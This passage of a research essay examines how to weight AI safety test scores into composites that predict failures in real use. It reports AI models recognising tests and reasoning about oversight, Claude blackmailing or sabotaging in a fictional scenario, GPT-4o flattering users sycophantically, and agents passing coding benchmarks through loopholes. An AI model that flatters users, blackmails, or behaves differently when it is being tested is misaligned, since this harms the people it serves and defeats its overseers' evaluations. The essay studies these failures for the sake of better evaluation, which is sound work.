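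Both rankings come from tests, so this evidence doesn't show how well either one predicts failures in use. The scores are so similar that the choice of weights between them would hardly matter.

### Tests that look like tests

Models often recognise artificial tests, but replayed conversations largely avoid this problem. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from evaluations or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated deployment.

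A model that can recognise a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned being tested in 1.2% of cases in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% in production. It reasoned about oversight more broadly in 62% to 76% of those tests and 0.12% of production conversations.

Awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain the prediction errors of Challenging Prompts, however, since those prompts come from real conversations. Their main weakness as predictors may be that the researchers chose cases earlier models got wrong. A new model can improve on those cases without improving on the requests that make up most of its traffic.

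### Medical advice and AI devices

No other AI developer seems to have published a comparison like OpenAI's. The closest evidence from elsewhere is a medical study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. That is a reason for concern about the overall level of failure, but it doesn't by itself show that better-scoring models fail as often as worse-scoring ones.

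Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested prediction more directly. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants consulted one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly the internet.

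Given the full descriptions, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. Users often left out important symptoms or failed to recognise the correct one among the chatbot's suggestions.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether two tests without human participants would have predicted these results. The first used 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, matched to the ten problems. Models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well their users did. On some problems, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly, but fewer than 20% of its users got the right answer. In the second test, another AI model played the patient. For choosing the right kind of care, a 10-point rise in the simulated patients' success went with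 a rise of only 2 to 3 points among real people. For naming medical conditions, there was no relation between the two.

These comparisons are across medical problems rather than models, so they show that the tests can't identify which problems a chatbot will handle badly. With only three models, the study provides little evidence about whether the tests rank chatbots correctly. The ranking also depends on the criterion. Command R+ did worst when given the full descriptions, yet it mentioned a relevant condition in 73% of its conversations with people, the highest share of the three. Its users then listed the fewest relevant conditions in their final answers. The differences are small and may be partly due to chance, but a composite tuned to predict one of these outcomes might predict the other poorly.

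The participants in this study were acting out a scenario, and the chatbots date from 2024. Users may get better questions from newer models. But the gap the study found arises in the interaction between the model and the user, so an exam without users can't measure it, however heavily the exam is weighted.

Coding agents have a similar gap. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that software maintainers would not accept half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark. Benchmark scores would then exaggerate quality, and they could also rank agents wrongly if that share varies between agents, which the paper gives reasons to suspect. Some agents pass by finding the answer in a project's history, and others fail because a tool is missing. A pass-or-fail score also doesn't distinguish an agent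 that makes a small syntax error from one that deletes a whole branch of code.

American medical device records come closer to the long-run data this question needs, because regulators approve a device and then log any recall. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices, of which 60 had been recalled. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Larger companies may sell more units, giving people more chances to notice a fault, which would distort recall counts in the same way that popularity distorts AI incident counts.

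Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, presumably including many of the same ones. Of the devices without a clinical performance study, 7.8% had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The researchers fitted a model with 11 device characteristics and 20 kinds of reported problem. Because the data included only 43 recalls, they used a Bayesian method that pulls weak effects strongly towards zero. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study (plausible range about 2% to 17%) and 3.7% with one (about 1% to 13%).

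The threefold difference in the raw figures thus shrank to a factor of 1.3, partly because other characteristics, such as whether the software comes with its own hardware, also predict recalls. The 1.3 figure is very uncertain. Both studies record only whether clinical evidence existed, not how well the device performed in it. Many of the predictors Ren and colleagues used are problems reported after approval, so nobody could have used them to forecast a recall before the device went on sale.

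## When models are trained to the test and usage changes

Weights fitted to earlier models will suit the next one only if each test still relates to failures in the same way. That is a risky assumption for AI, because developers want good scores and can train for them, and people keep finding new uses for the models.

### Training on the test

One of Anthropic's tests puts a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the model behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. Training on examples that also explained the ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%. Yet training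 on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

The researchers got the same improvement on the test from a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advises users on their own ethical dilemmas, and the model trained this way also did better in an audit. So two versions of a model can have the same test score and behave differently elsewhere, and no weight on that test can distinguish them. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. In unfamiliar situations, however, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

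In an invented example, three tests correlate with one another at 0.5. The first correlates with failure rates at 0.68 and the other two at 0.46 each, so the best weights for a composite score are 70%, 15% and 15%. Developers notice which test counts most and train on it, some much harder than others. Scores on the first test vary as much as before, but they now depend only on how hard each developer trained and no longer correlate with failure rates or the other tests.

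| Weights | Validity before | Validity after |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned (70%, 15%, 15%) | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Equal | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| First test dropped, others equal | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Tuned weights lose about three quarters of their validity, while equal weights lose less than a third. Tuned weights also make the first test more tempting to train on, because improving on it by one standard deviation moves the tuned composite by 0.7 and the equal-weight composite by only 0.33.

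Training to the test distorts the ranking of models when developers do it to different degrees. If every model's score on the first test improved by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, although forecasts of the failure rate would be too low. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) shows this in a general model of people who can distort the measurements used to score them. A forecaster can subtract a distortion that is the same for everyone, but can't tell an uneven one from real differences in quality.

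Equal weights are more vulnerable than tuned weights when the test that is easiest to improve on was never informative. Suppose two tests each correlate with failures at 0.6 and with each other at 0.5. A third tests whether a model refuses crudely worded harmful requests, which is unrelated to failures in use. Tuned weights leave out the third test and have a validity of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for equal weights. Then some developers train their models on stock refusals and others don't, which triples the spread of scores on the third test. Validity falls to 0.35 for equal weights and stays at 0.69 for tuned ones. If a model is one standard deviation riskier than average on both informative tests but three of the original standard deviations safer on the third, equal weights give it a composite of −1, so it looks safer than average. Restandardising the third test on the new models would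 bring the validity of equal weights back to 0.60.

The best experimental evidence on gaming comes from people rather than AI developers. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) recruited 1,557 people in Kenya and installed an app that guessed traits such as income from their phone use. Some could earn money if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. When the researchers revealed the formula, the predictive performance of ordinary fitted weights fell by 23% on average. The researchers had also measured how easily people changed each behaviour, by paying them to change one at a time. Weights that allowed for this lost only about 8%. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because sending more texts doesn't make anyone richer, whereas training on a safety test may make a model somewhat safer.

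### Recognised tests and new uses

A test can also become less informative without anyone training on it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A weight fitted to older models that couldn't do this would be too large for newer ones that can.

Equal weights offer less protection here, because a model that recognises one artificial test probably recognises others. If nine tests have independent errors of the same size, averaging them cuts the typical error to a third, but it doesn't reduce an error from a single cause that lowers all nine scores together. Including some tests that models rarely recognise, such as replayed conversations, would help more.

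The best weights change when usage changes, even if the models and tests stay the same. A model's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates on each kind of use, weighted by that use's share of traffic. If agent tasks grow from 5% to 40% of traffic, a test that predicts failures in agent tasks should get eight times as much weight as before, and a test of ordinary chat should get over a third less. The developer can use its usage logs to adjust the weights, but equal weights don't reflect these changes.

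Safety training can fall behind changes in use too. Kutasov and colleagues report that when Anthropic trained Claude 4 to be harmless, it used nearly all chats in which the model had no tools. Such training had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but not for models that used tools to carry out tasks.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version was clearly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

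OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before releasing a model update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests used in release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of users' positive signals, and later said that this was the wrong call.

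No reweighting of the existing evaluations would have caught the problem, because none of them measured it. The testers' doubts were a usable predictor, and a composite that gave them enough weight would have stopped the release. But looking only at a failed release favours whoever objected to it, so how much weight the doubts should get also depends on how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI does not report this, and it had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which is too few to fit a weight anyway.

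The user trial may have been misleading. People often like agreeable answers, so a model may get better ratings because it flatters them. If so, a developer that counted user approval as evidence of safety would give it a weight with the wrong sign for this kind of failure, which usually hurts predictions far more than getting the weight's size wrong. The trial also wasn't independent of the training, because the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's user trials rely partly on the same kind of ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

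OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy, a predictor that had been missing from its release process. It also committed to a veto, under which problems with deception or personality would block a launch even when user trials look good.

### Averages, vetoes and worst categories

In any weighted sum, good results can offset a very bad one. Suppose a model is four standard deviations riskier than average on a weapons test and half a standard deviation safer on each of nine other tests. Its equal-weight composite is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, so it looks slightly safer than average. Tuned weights could obscure the weapons risk even more, since a test for a rare harm usually gets little predictive weight.

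A *veto threshold* is a limit on one test that no other result can offset. A *worst-category rule* uses only the model's riskiest score, which is +4 here.

The effect of a veto depends on how strict it is, as the US government's hospital ratings show. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, averages 52 standardised measures within five groups, then gives four groups a weight of 22% each and the fifth 12% (*Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings*, 2026). These weights allowed a hospital to get the top rating of five stars while ranking in the worst quarter for safety. In 2026 the agency capped such hospitals at four stars, which affected 15 of 3,203. Starting in 2027, hospitals in the worst quarter for safety will lose a star unless they have only one. In data from 2024, the cap would have affected 14 of 2,847 hospitals, while the loss of a star would have affected 459, according to Mondaq's *CMS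 updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*. The cap affects so few because hospitals with poor safety scores rarely earned five stars anyway. An AI developer worried about weapons would need a fixed limit, because both of these rules are relative and a quarter of hospitals will fall below the line however safe they all become.

Whether one bad answer should trigger a veto depends on how common the failure is. Kaur works out what a single failure in 520 prompts implies. If a model fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time, one failure is reassuring. We would expect about five failures at the higher rate and three at the lower, so seeing only one multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about seven. If the rates are instead 0.01% and 0.005%, one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while no failures lowers them by only about 3%. A failure that testers can reproduce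 also shows that the model is capable of the harmful act, and clean results can't rule out that capability.

Vetoes therefore suit severe, rare harms, while averages suit common, milder ones whose total matters more than any single case. But a veto on a rare harm requires a very large test. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the higher and lower failure rates are equally likely at first. By Kaur's calculation, the developer needs 915 clean responses before release if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but about 92,000 if they are 0.01% and 0.005%. Here the severity of the harm determines how much evidence the developer needs, which a weight in an average can't do.

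Vetoes also produce false alarms. If a developer applies 20 of them and each has a 2% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, about a third of safe models will fail at least one. The worst-category rule is even more sensitive to chance. If an average model takes ten tests with independent, equally large errors, its worst score will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations worse than average. The rule works best with a few categories that are similar in severity and measured about equally well.

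### Refitting the weights

Supporters of tuning can reply that a developer can refit the weights on newer models, and the new fit can drop a test that is no longer informative. With equal weights, that test still counts until somebody removes it.

In the example with the 70% weight, Browne's formula gives a validity of about 0.41 for weights refitted on ten models released after the first test lost its value. That is more than double the 0.18 of the old tuned weights, but still below the 0.46 of equal weights. The refitted weights would catch up with equal weights at about 18 models. OpenAI's study of production rates covered four releases in roughly seven months, and at that pace 18 releases would take around three years. By then, developers might have trained on a different test.

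Deciding whether to drop one test takes less data than refitting all the weights. About nine new models would usually be enough to tell whether a test that used to correlate with failures at 0.68 now has no relation to them. If it has none, the developer could drop it and weight the other two tests equally, for a validity of 0.53. For a weaker test that used to correlate at 0.3, the same check would need about 45 new models.

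Refitting can also set off another round of gaming. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three behaviours, and regression put almost all the weight on the one that was easiest to fake. The average squared error was 0.27 before people responded to the formula and about 3,960 afterwards. Refitting reduced it to 626 the first time, 8.4 the second and 4.4 the third. Weights chosen from the start to allow for gaming had an error of 1.9. In this case, allowing for gaming made the two main weights nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.54, compared with 3.04 and 0.06 in the original regression.

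Even endless refitting may not produce the best weights. In an example from *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), the best weight on a measurement is 1 before anyone games it. Repeated refitting settles at 0.7, but 0.6 would predict better, because people would have less reason to distort the measurement and it would become more informative. A regression on the new data would then give 0.75, so whoever sets the weight has to commit to keeping it at 0.6. Ball extends the analysis to several measurements and finds that the best score gives some of them less weight than seems warranted and others more. The more informative a measurement is, or the more people differ in their ability to distort it, the further its weight should fall. These results apply best to scores that an outside body publishes about many companies. They apply less well to a developer's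 private composite because other companies can't respond to it, although the developer's own staff may still train on the tests in it.

Frequent changes also make a score hard to interpret. CMS used to set the weights within each group of hospital measures with a statistical model, based on how the measures correlated with one another. Rush University Medical Center found that a single measure accounted for about 98% of the safety score, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Hospital says CMS star rating system has been wrong for two years*. That measure was at first a broad index of patient safety, but in the ratings calculated in July 2018 it was complications from hip and knee surgery, which affect far fewer patients, according to Chicago Booth. The agency switched to simple averages in 2020 and now sets the group weights in advance, according to American Hospital Association's *Understanding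 CMS' Changes to Hospital Overall Star Ratings* (2022). It had never fitted the old weights to later outcomes, so the episode is evidence that data-driven weights can be unstable, but not that tuned weights predict badly.

A developer can get an earlier warning by keeping some tests out of training. If scores improve on the tests used in training but not on the held-out tests, as in Anthropic's experiment, the developer has reason to reduce the weight of the tests used in training before any new failure records arrive. The warning works only while the held-out tests stay out of training, so the developer also has to avoid using them to choose training methods.

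## What data and study design could settle the question

The best weights can change when developers train models on the tests or when usage shifts, so a fair comparison requires fixing every forecast before a model is released and counting the failures afterwards. AI developers already have much of the data needed, but they release too few models to reveal a small difference between weightings in a reasonable time.

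### What counts as one case

The natural unit of analysis is a model release, which has one set of test scores and, later, one set of failure rates. Measuring 20 categories of misbehaviour in each of four releases would not give 80 independent cases, because the categories in one release share a model, a group of users, a grader and the software around the model. An unusually permissive model, for example, will probably have high failure rates in several categories at once.

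A rough correction divides the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1) × a × b

where m is the number of categories per release, a is the correlation between the composite scores of two categories in the same release, and b is the same correlation for the failure rates. If a and b are both 0.5, the divisor for 20 categories is 5.75, so the 80 results carry about as much information as 14 independent ones.

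Deployments by individual organisations, such as a bank's customer-service agent, could supply more distinct cases, but only if each organisation ran the tests on its own version of the system, with its own instructions, tools and permissions. Otherwise, if 50 companies each deployed the same five models, their 250 deployments would have only five different sets of test scores.

The main study should therefore treat each release as one case, with results by category as supporting detail.

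### Predictors and failures

Before a release, the researchers would register the tests, whether a higher score on each should raise or lower the predicted failure rate, the method of standardising scores, and all the forecasts. Five to ten tests would be enough, each with a stated reason to expect a link with failures. The averages and standard deviations used to standardise the scores should come only from earlier models.

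Scores also have to be comparable across releases. OpenAI had changed its graders since GPT-5's release, so Williams and colleagues recalculated that model's scores on the difficult prompts. A longer study would need continued access to old models, or at least to their answers.

The outcome to predict would be failures per 100,000 conversations or agent tasks in a fixed period, such as days 7 to 21 after release, which Williams and colleagues used. Agent tasks vary greatly in length, so the study should also record how many actions each agent took. It should report rates separately for each kind of use, because otherwise a shift from chat to agents could look like a change in the model. The same records would then supply the traffic shares that Yu and colleagues multiply by test failure rates.

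About 100 failures per release would be a sensible target. If true failure rates vary by 30% between models, 100 failures give the measured rates a reliability of 0.9, compared with 0.47 for ten failures. At 20 failures per 100,000 conversations, each release would need about 500,000 conversations.

Graders can reduce the number of conversations they need to grade by sampling more heavily where failures are likely and correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling, a method Williams and colleagues suggest for rare harms. Suppose the overall failure rate is 10 per 100,000, and a filter that takes little compute flags 1% of traffic containing 80% of the failures. With 100,000 graded conversations, the best split between flagged and other traffic cuts the standard error from 32% of the failure rate to 17%.

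The study also needs a way to count failures that nobody had listed in advance. Williams and colleagues searched their sample of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. A kind that occurred about three times per 100,000 conversations would almost certainly appear at least ten times in a sample that size, and they assumed that their search would find anything that common.

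### The competing forecasts

| Forecast | How to set it before release |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | Give every standardised test the same weight |
| Expert weights | Ask a panel how well each test will predict failures, and ask about severity separately |
| Regression weights | Fit them to earlier releases |
| Shrunk weights | Start from equal weights and move towards the fitted ones by an amount chosen in advance |
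| Single best evaluation | Use the test that best predicted earlier releases |
| No change | Use the previous release's failure rate |

To compare these fairly, the researchers should turn every composite into a rate in the same way:

forecast rate = previous rate × e^(b × change in composite)

They would estimate b from earlier releases, separately for each composite. If b is 0.3 and the composite rises by 1, the forecast rate rises by 35%. If b is 0, the formula gives the no-change forecast, so a composite improves on that baseline only if changes in test scores help predict changes in the failure rate in use. Even with equal weights, they would need data on past failures to estimate b, although that is one number instead of one per test.

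Two more forecasts would help judge the results. Chan suggests comparing forecasters with a control group that knows only basic facts about a model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. If the composites predict no better than that group, the tests add little. A developer that can replay real conversations with the new model should also enter a forecast based on those replays.

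### Unseen releases and unseen developers

A developer wants to forecast its next model's failure rates, so researchers would fit the weights to all releases before a given date, forecast the next release, add its results to the data and repeat. They must keep every category of a release out of the fitting until the forecast is final. If they split the categories at random instead, the fitting data could include GPT-5.4's harassment rate, which would indicate that GPT-5.4 was permissive. The regression could then appear to predict GPT-5.4's hate rate while relying on results from the same release.

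A regulator or customer may need to judge a company that has no track record. To test forecasts for such a company, the researchers would leave out all of one developer's releases, fit the weights to the other developers' releases and forecast the ones left out, repeating this for each developer. Regression could predict new releases from known developers well but releases from a new developer badly, for example if it gives a large weight to a test that mainly distinguishes one company's models from another's. A new company has no previous failure rate, so the baseline would have to be the average rate of the other developers.

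The same distinction applies to significance tests. If two forecasts are equally good, each difference in their scores is as likely to favour one as the other. A *sign-flip test* recalculates the average difference with every possible combination of signs and counts how many of these averages are at least as extreme as the real one. Williams and colleagues flipped signs by category. Nine categories have 512 combinations, and their p-value of 0.047 corresponds to 24 of them. This treats the categories as independent, although all nine came from one release. A study that flips signs by release or by developer needs at least five of them to reach the 5% level in a one-sided test, and with exactly five, all must favour the same forecast.

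### Scoring forecasts of rare failures

The study could score forecasts as Williams and colleagues did, with the *binomial negative log-likelihood*. If K of N conversations fail and the forecast rate is p,

penalty = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)]

and a lower penalty is better. Suppose 20 of 100,000 conversations fail.

| Forecast per 100,000 | Penalty | Excess over a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
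| 10 | 194.2 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 190.3 | 0 |
| 40 | 196.5 | 6.1 |

If 20 failures occur, forecasts of 10 and 40 are both wrong by a factor of two, but that count is about ten times as likely under the forecast of 10. A forecast of zero would receive an infinite penalty if even one failure occurred, so forecasts based on counts of zero need the half-failure adjustment described earlier.

With this rule, forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating the rate they expect. A rule that penalized errors in one direction more heavily would lose that property. Chan warns that punishing underestimates of a model's capabilities more than overestimates could encourage developers to overestimate them.

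Large samples can make the evidence look stronger than it is. With a million conversations and the same rates, the actual count would be billions of times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one. That would show which forecast was better for this release, but not which method will be better for the next one. Researchers should therefore calculate the average penalty per conversation for each release, then compare the methods across releases.

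### How many releases the study needs

The penalty is the right measure for comparing a composite with the no-change baseline. Correlation can't be used there because the baseline always predicts zero change, so its correlation with the outcome is undefined. For comparing two sets of weights, however, validity is easier to interpret and makes the required sample size simple to calculate.

Both composites predict the same failures, so their validities are not independent. Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin (1992), in *Comparing Correlated Correlation Coefficients*, give a test that allows for this. Call the two validities r₁ and r₂, and the correlation between the composites c. The test converts each validity to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which makes its random error closer to bell-shaped. Solving their formula for the number of cases gives

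n = 3 + 2(1 − c)h × (2.80/(z₁ − z₂))²

where h = (1 − fq)/(1 − q), q is the average of r₁² and r₂², and f = (1 − c)/(2(1 − q)), with a maximum of 1. The 2.80 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

The last column below assumes that five developers each release six models a year and that all 30 count as independent. Six a year is roughly the pace of the four OpenAI releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

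| Comparison | Validities | Correlation between composites | Cases needed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 0.43 and 0.40 | 0.95 | 720 | 24 |
| Three-test example | 0.76 and 0.73 | 0.96 | 330 | 11 |
| Larger gap | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.80 | 250 | 8 |
| Equal weights and old tuned weights, after training on the main test | 0.46 and 0.18 | 0.77 | 45 | 1.5 |

A study could therefore detect a collapse like the one in the last row fairly soon, but would need decades to detect the small gap in the first row. These times are underestimates, because one developer's releases are not fully independent. A validity of 0.43 instead of 0.40 would make little practical difference to a developer, so the study could reasonably ignore gaps that small.

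Testing both composites on the same releases requires far fewer models than testing each on a separate set, which would take about 12,000 models per set to detect the small gap. Even with shared releases, very small studies can detect only huge differences. In a 15-person example from Meng and colleagues, one predictor correlates at 0.63 with the outcome and another at −0.03, yet the 95% confidence interval for the difference just includes zero.

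The choice of statistical test also matters. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, simulated ten tests for this kind of comparison. Five had false-alarm rates far from the intended 5% in some conditions, even with bell-shaped data. The other five performed similarly to one another, but none was reliable for every other shape of data tried. Failure rates are usually skewed, so the researchers should take their logarithms and check the result by resampling whole developers. They should also name the test in advance. Of the 27 psychology papers García‐Pérez found from 2023 that used one popular program for such comparisons, ten did not report which test they used.

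### Production rates from several laboratories

Pooled production rates would be the best source. Each company could run the same grader on its own traffic and share only the counts and test scores, not the conversations. But OpenAI's graders for misleading behaviour read the model's full private reasoning, so a common grader would need the same access at every company. When Williams and colleagues removed that access in their study of public chats, the typical error for these categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

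Wei and Heim describe a voluntary system that NASA runs for reporting aviation safety problems on behalf of the American regulator. NASA does not regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity, which has helped it win people's trust and encourages them to report. A similar body could hold the AI failure rates and publish only the comparison of tuned and equal weights.

Developers could also create more cases without releasing more models. They often have several versions of a model with different safety training, and they could replay the same real conversations with each. They could then test how well each composite predicts the failure rates in the replays. This would show whether tuning helps to predict behaviour in realistic conversations, but not whether it helps to predict failures after release. Versions from one training run also have much in common, so 100 of them would provide much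 less evidence than 100 independent cases.

### Agents inside companies

Companies that use coding agents can log every action, which makes exposure easier to measure than with public incident reports. Williams and colleagues studied about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. Each record could involve hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could do real damage, so the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses.

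To make the simulation realistic, the researchers gave the simulating model the original record, a copy of the code from the same date, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. A GPT-5.4 judge tried to tell real records from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, the rate was 11.6%. The researchers also used the method to forecast GPT-5.5's rates of misbehaviour, so internal coding is a promising place to test composites next.

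The study would need to cover several companies, because one company's engineers are not typical users. It should also record what each agent has permission to do.

### Crashes of automated vehicles

Automated vehicles offer a public record of AI failures. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has legally required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated system was driving at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. For cars and other light vehicles, the number rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, with another 434 in the first half of 2025. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, an independent tracker, had matched 2,686 reports from 11 manufacturers to known fleets, with the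 latest crashes dated July 2026, though one crash can have more than one report.

Most of these crashes are poor evidence of bad driving by the software. The automated vehicle was the one struck in 97% of the rear-end crashes and 94% of the sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. In about 60% of crashes with the system engaged, the automated vehicle was standing still. A better criterion would count only crashes that the automated vehicle helped to cause.

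The reports also can't be used on their own to calculate crash rates, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Companies can also ask to keep the software version confidential, and without it a researcher can't match a crash to a release. Since June 2025, they no longer have to report a minor crash if another vehicle hit theirs and the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000, so counts may have fallen without any improvement in safety. Near misses would have provided more data, but NHTSA rejected a proposal to add them because of the extra reporting burden (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

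Researchers can fill some of these gaps. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) combined the crash reports with mileage from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. They read the crash descriptions and judged 22% of the crashes serious enough, or possibly serious enough, for a reasonable person to report to the police. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had a 68% lower crash rate than human drivers in the same areas and years. They warn that reading every description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

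At that 22% share, about 110 of the 495 crashes in 2024 would be serious enough to report to police. If they were spread evenly over 11 manufacturers, each would have about ten, too few to measure differences between companies well, let alone between software versions.

Suitable predictors are only now appearing. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes estimating a vehicle's crash rate in simulated traffic where other drivers make human errors. The method adjusts the probability of each error until the simulated crashes match the mix seen on real roads. No study seems to have combined such scores from several companies and checked them against later crashes. A study of about 11 companies could compare one or two simple composites but not fit many weights.

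### Recalls of AI medical devices

AI medical devices provide more separate products, and an existing study predicts their failures. *PROACTIVE-AI* (Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026) describes a model trained to distinguish 59 recalled devices from 1,243 others. The model used decision trees rather than a single set of weights, and its predictors included clinical testing, the manufacturer and the number of earlier devices cited in the application for approval. On a random fifth of the devices, its area under the curve was 0.961, far above the 0.77 that GAO got for truck crashes.

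That figure is probably much too high as an estimate of how well the model would predict new recalls. The researchers took the recalled devices from a data set with 82 columns and the others from one with 21. They used a language model to fill in missing values, mainly for the recalled devices. The prediction model may therefore have learned to recognise how a record was compiled. The random split also put devices from the same manufacturer in both the training and test sets, and the manufacturer was one of the strongest predictors. The test set had only about 12 recalled devices, and the model identified ten of them.

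Grasel and colleagues did not test equal weights, but a study could feasibly compare them with tuned weights on devices. An equal-weight score could give one point each for having no clinical study, coming from a publicly traded company, combining software with hardware and citing few earlier devices. If this score correlates at 0.95 with the best-weighted score, and recalled devices average one standard deviation above the rest on the best-weighted score, regression on the four predictors would need about 27 recalls to predict as well as the equal-weight score.

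The available data contain few independent failures. Lee and colleagues estimated that 96.6% of devices went a year without a recall, which implies that about 32 of their 950 devices were recalled within a year. They counted 182 recalls, but these came from only 60 devices, so the recalls are not all independent. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. The result of a test on unseen companies would therefore depend heavily on which companies the researchers held out.

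Researchers identified these four risk factors from recall records, so a fair test of the equal-weight score would need devices approved since then. It should follow each device for the same length of time, because older devices have had longer to fail. In Ren and colleagues' data, half of the recalls came more than 458 days after approval, so a one-year follow-up would miss more than half of them. A two-year follow-up would catch more but delay the answer.

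A clear result here would show whether a few dozen failures are enough for tuned weights to improve predictions about AI products. It would be little help in deciding how to weight jailbreak and bias tests, because the device predictors are mostly facts about companies and paperwork.

### How to read the results

The researchers should decide in advance how large a difference matters. A gap in validity of 0.05 is a reasonable threshold. They should then commit to rules like these for unseen releases.

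| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Regression or shrunk weights beat equal weights by at least 0.05, the 95% interval excludes zero, and they also beat no change | Use tuned weights |
| Equal weights beat regression and shrunk weights, or the interval rules out a tuned advantage of 0.05, and equal weights also beat no change | Use equal weights |
| No composite beats no change or the single best evaluation | Use neither |
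| The interval includes both zero and a tuned advantage of 0.05 | Undecided |

If equal and tuned weights predict about equally well, equal weights are preferable because they need fewer failure records and are easier to explain. But showing that the two perform about equally also takes many cases. If both composites have a validity of 0.40 and correlate at 0.95 with each other, a study would need about 300 independent cases to show with reasonable confidence that their validities differ by less than 0.05.

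A win for shrunk weights would support Dawes's advice, with a small correction, if the weights are close to equal, but would count against it if they are close to the regression weights. If expert weights win, the panel knew something about the tests that the failure records did not yet show. If tuned weights win on unseen releases but lose on unseen developers, a developer should use them for its own models, but a regulator should not apply them to a new company.

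Two years of data from five developers would provide about 60 releases. Even if all 60 were independent, the study could reliably detect only a large gap, such as validities of 0.60 and 0.40 for two composites that correlate at 0.80. An inconclusive result is therefore quite likely.
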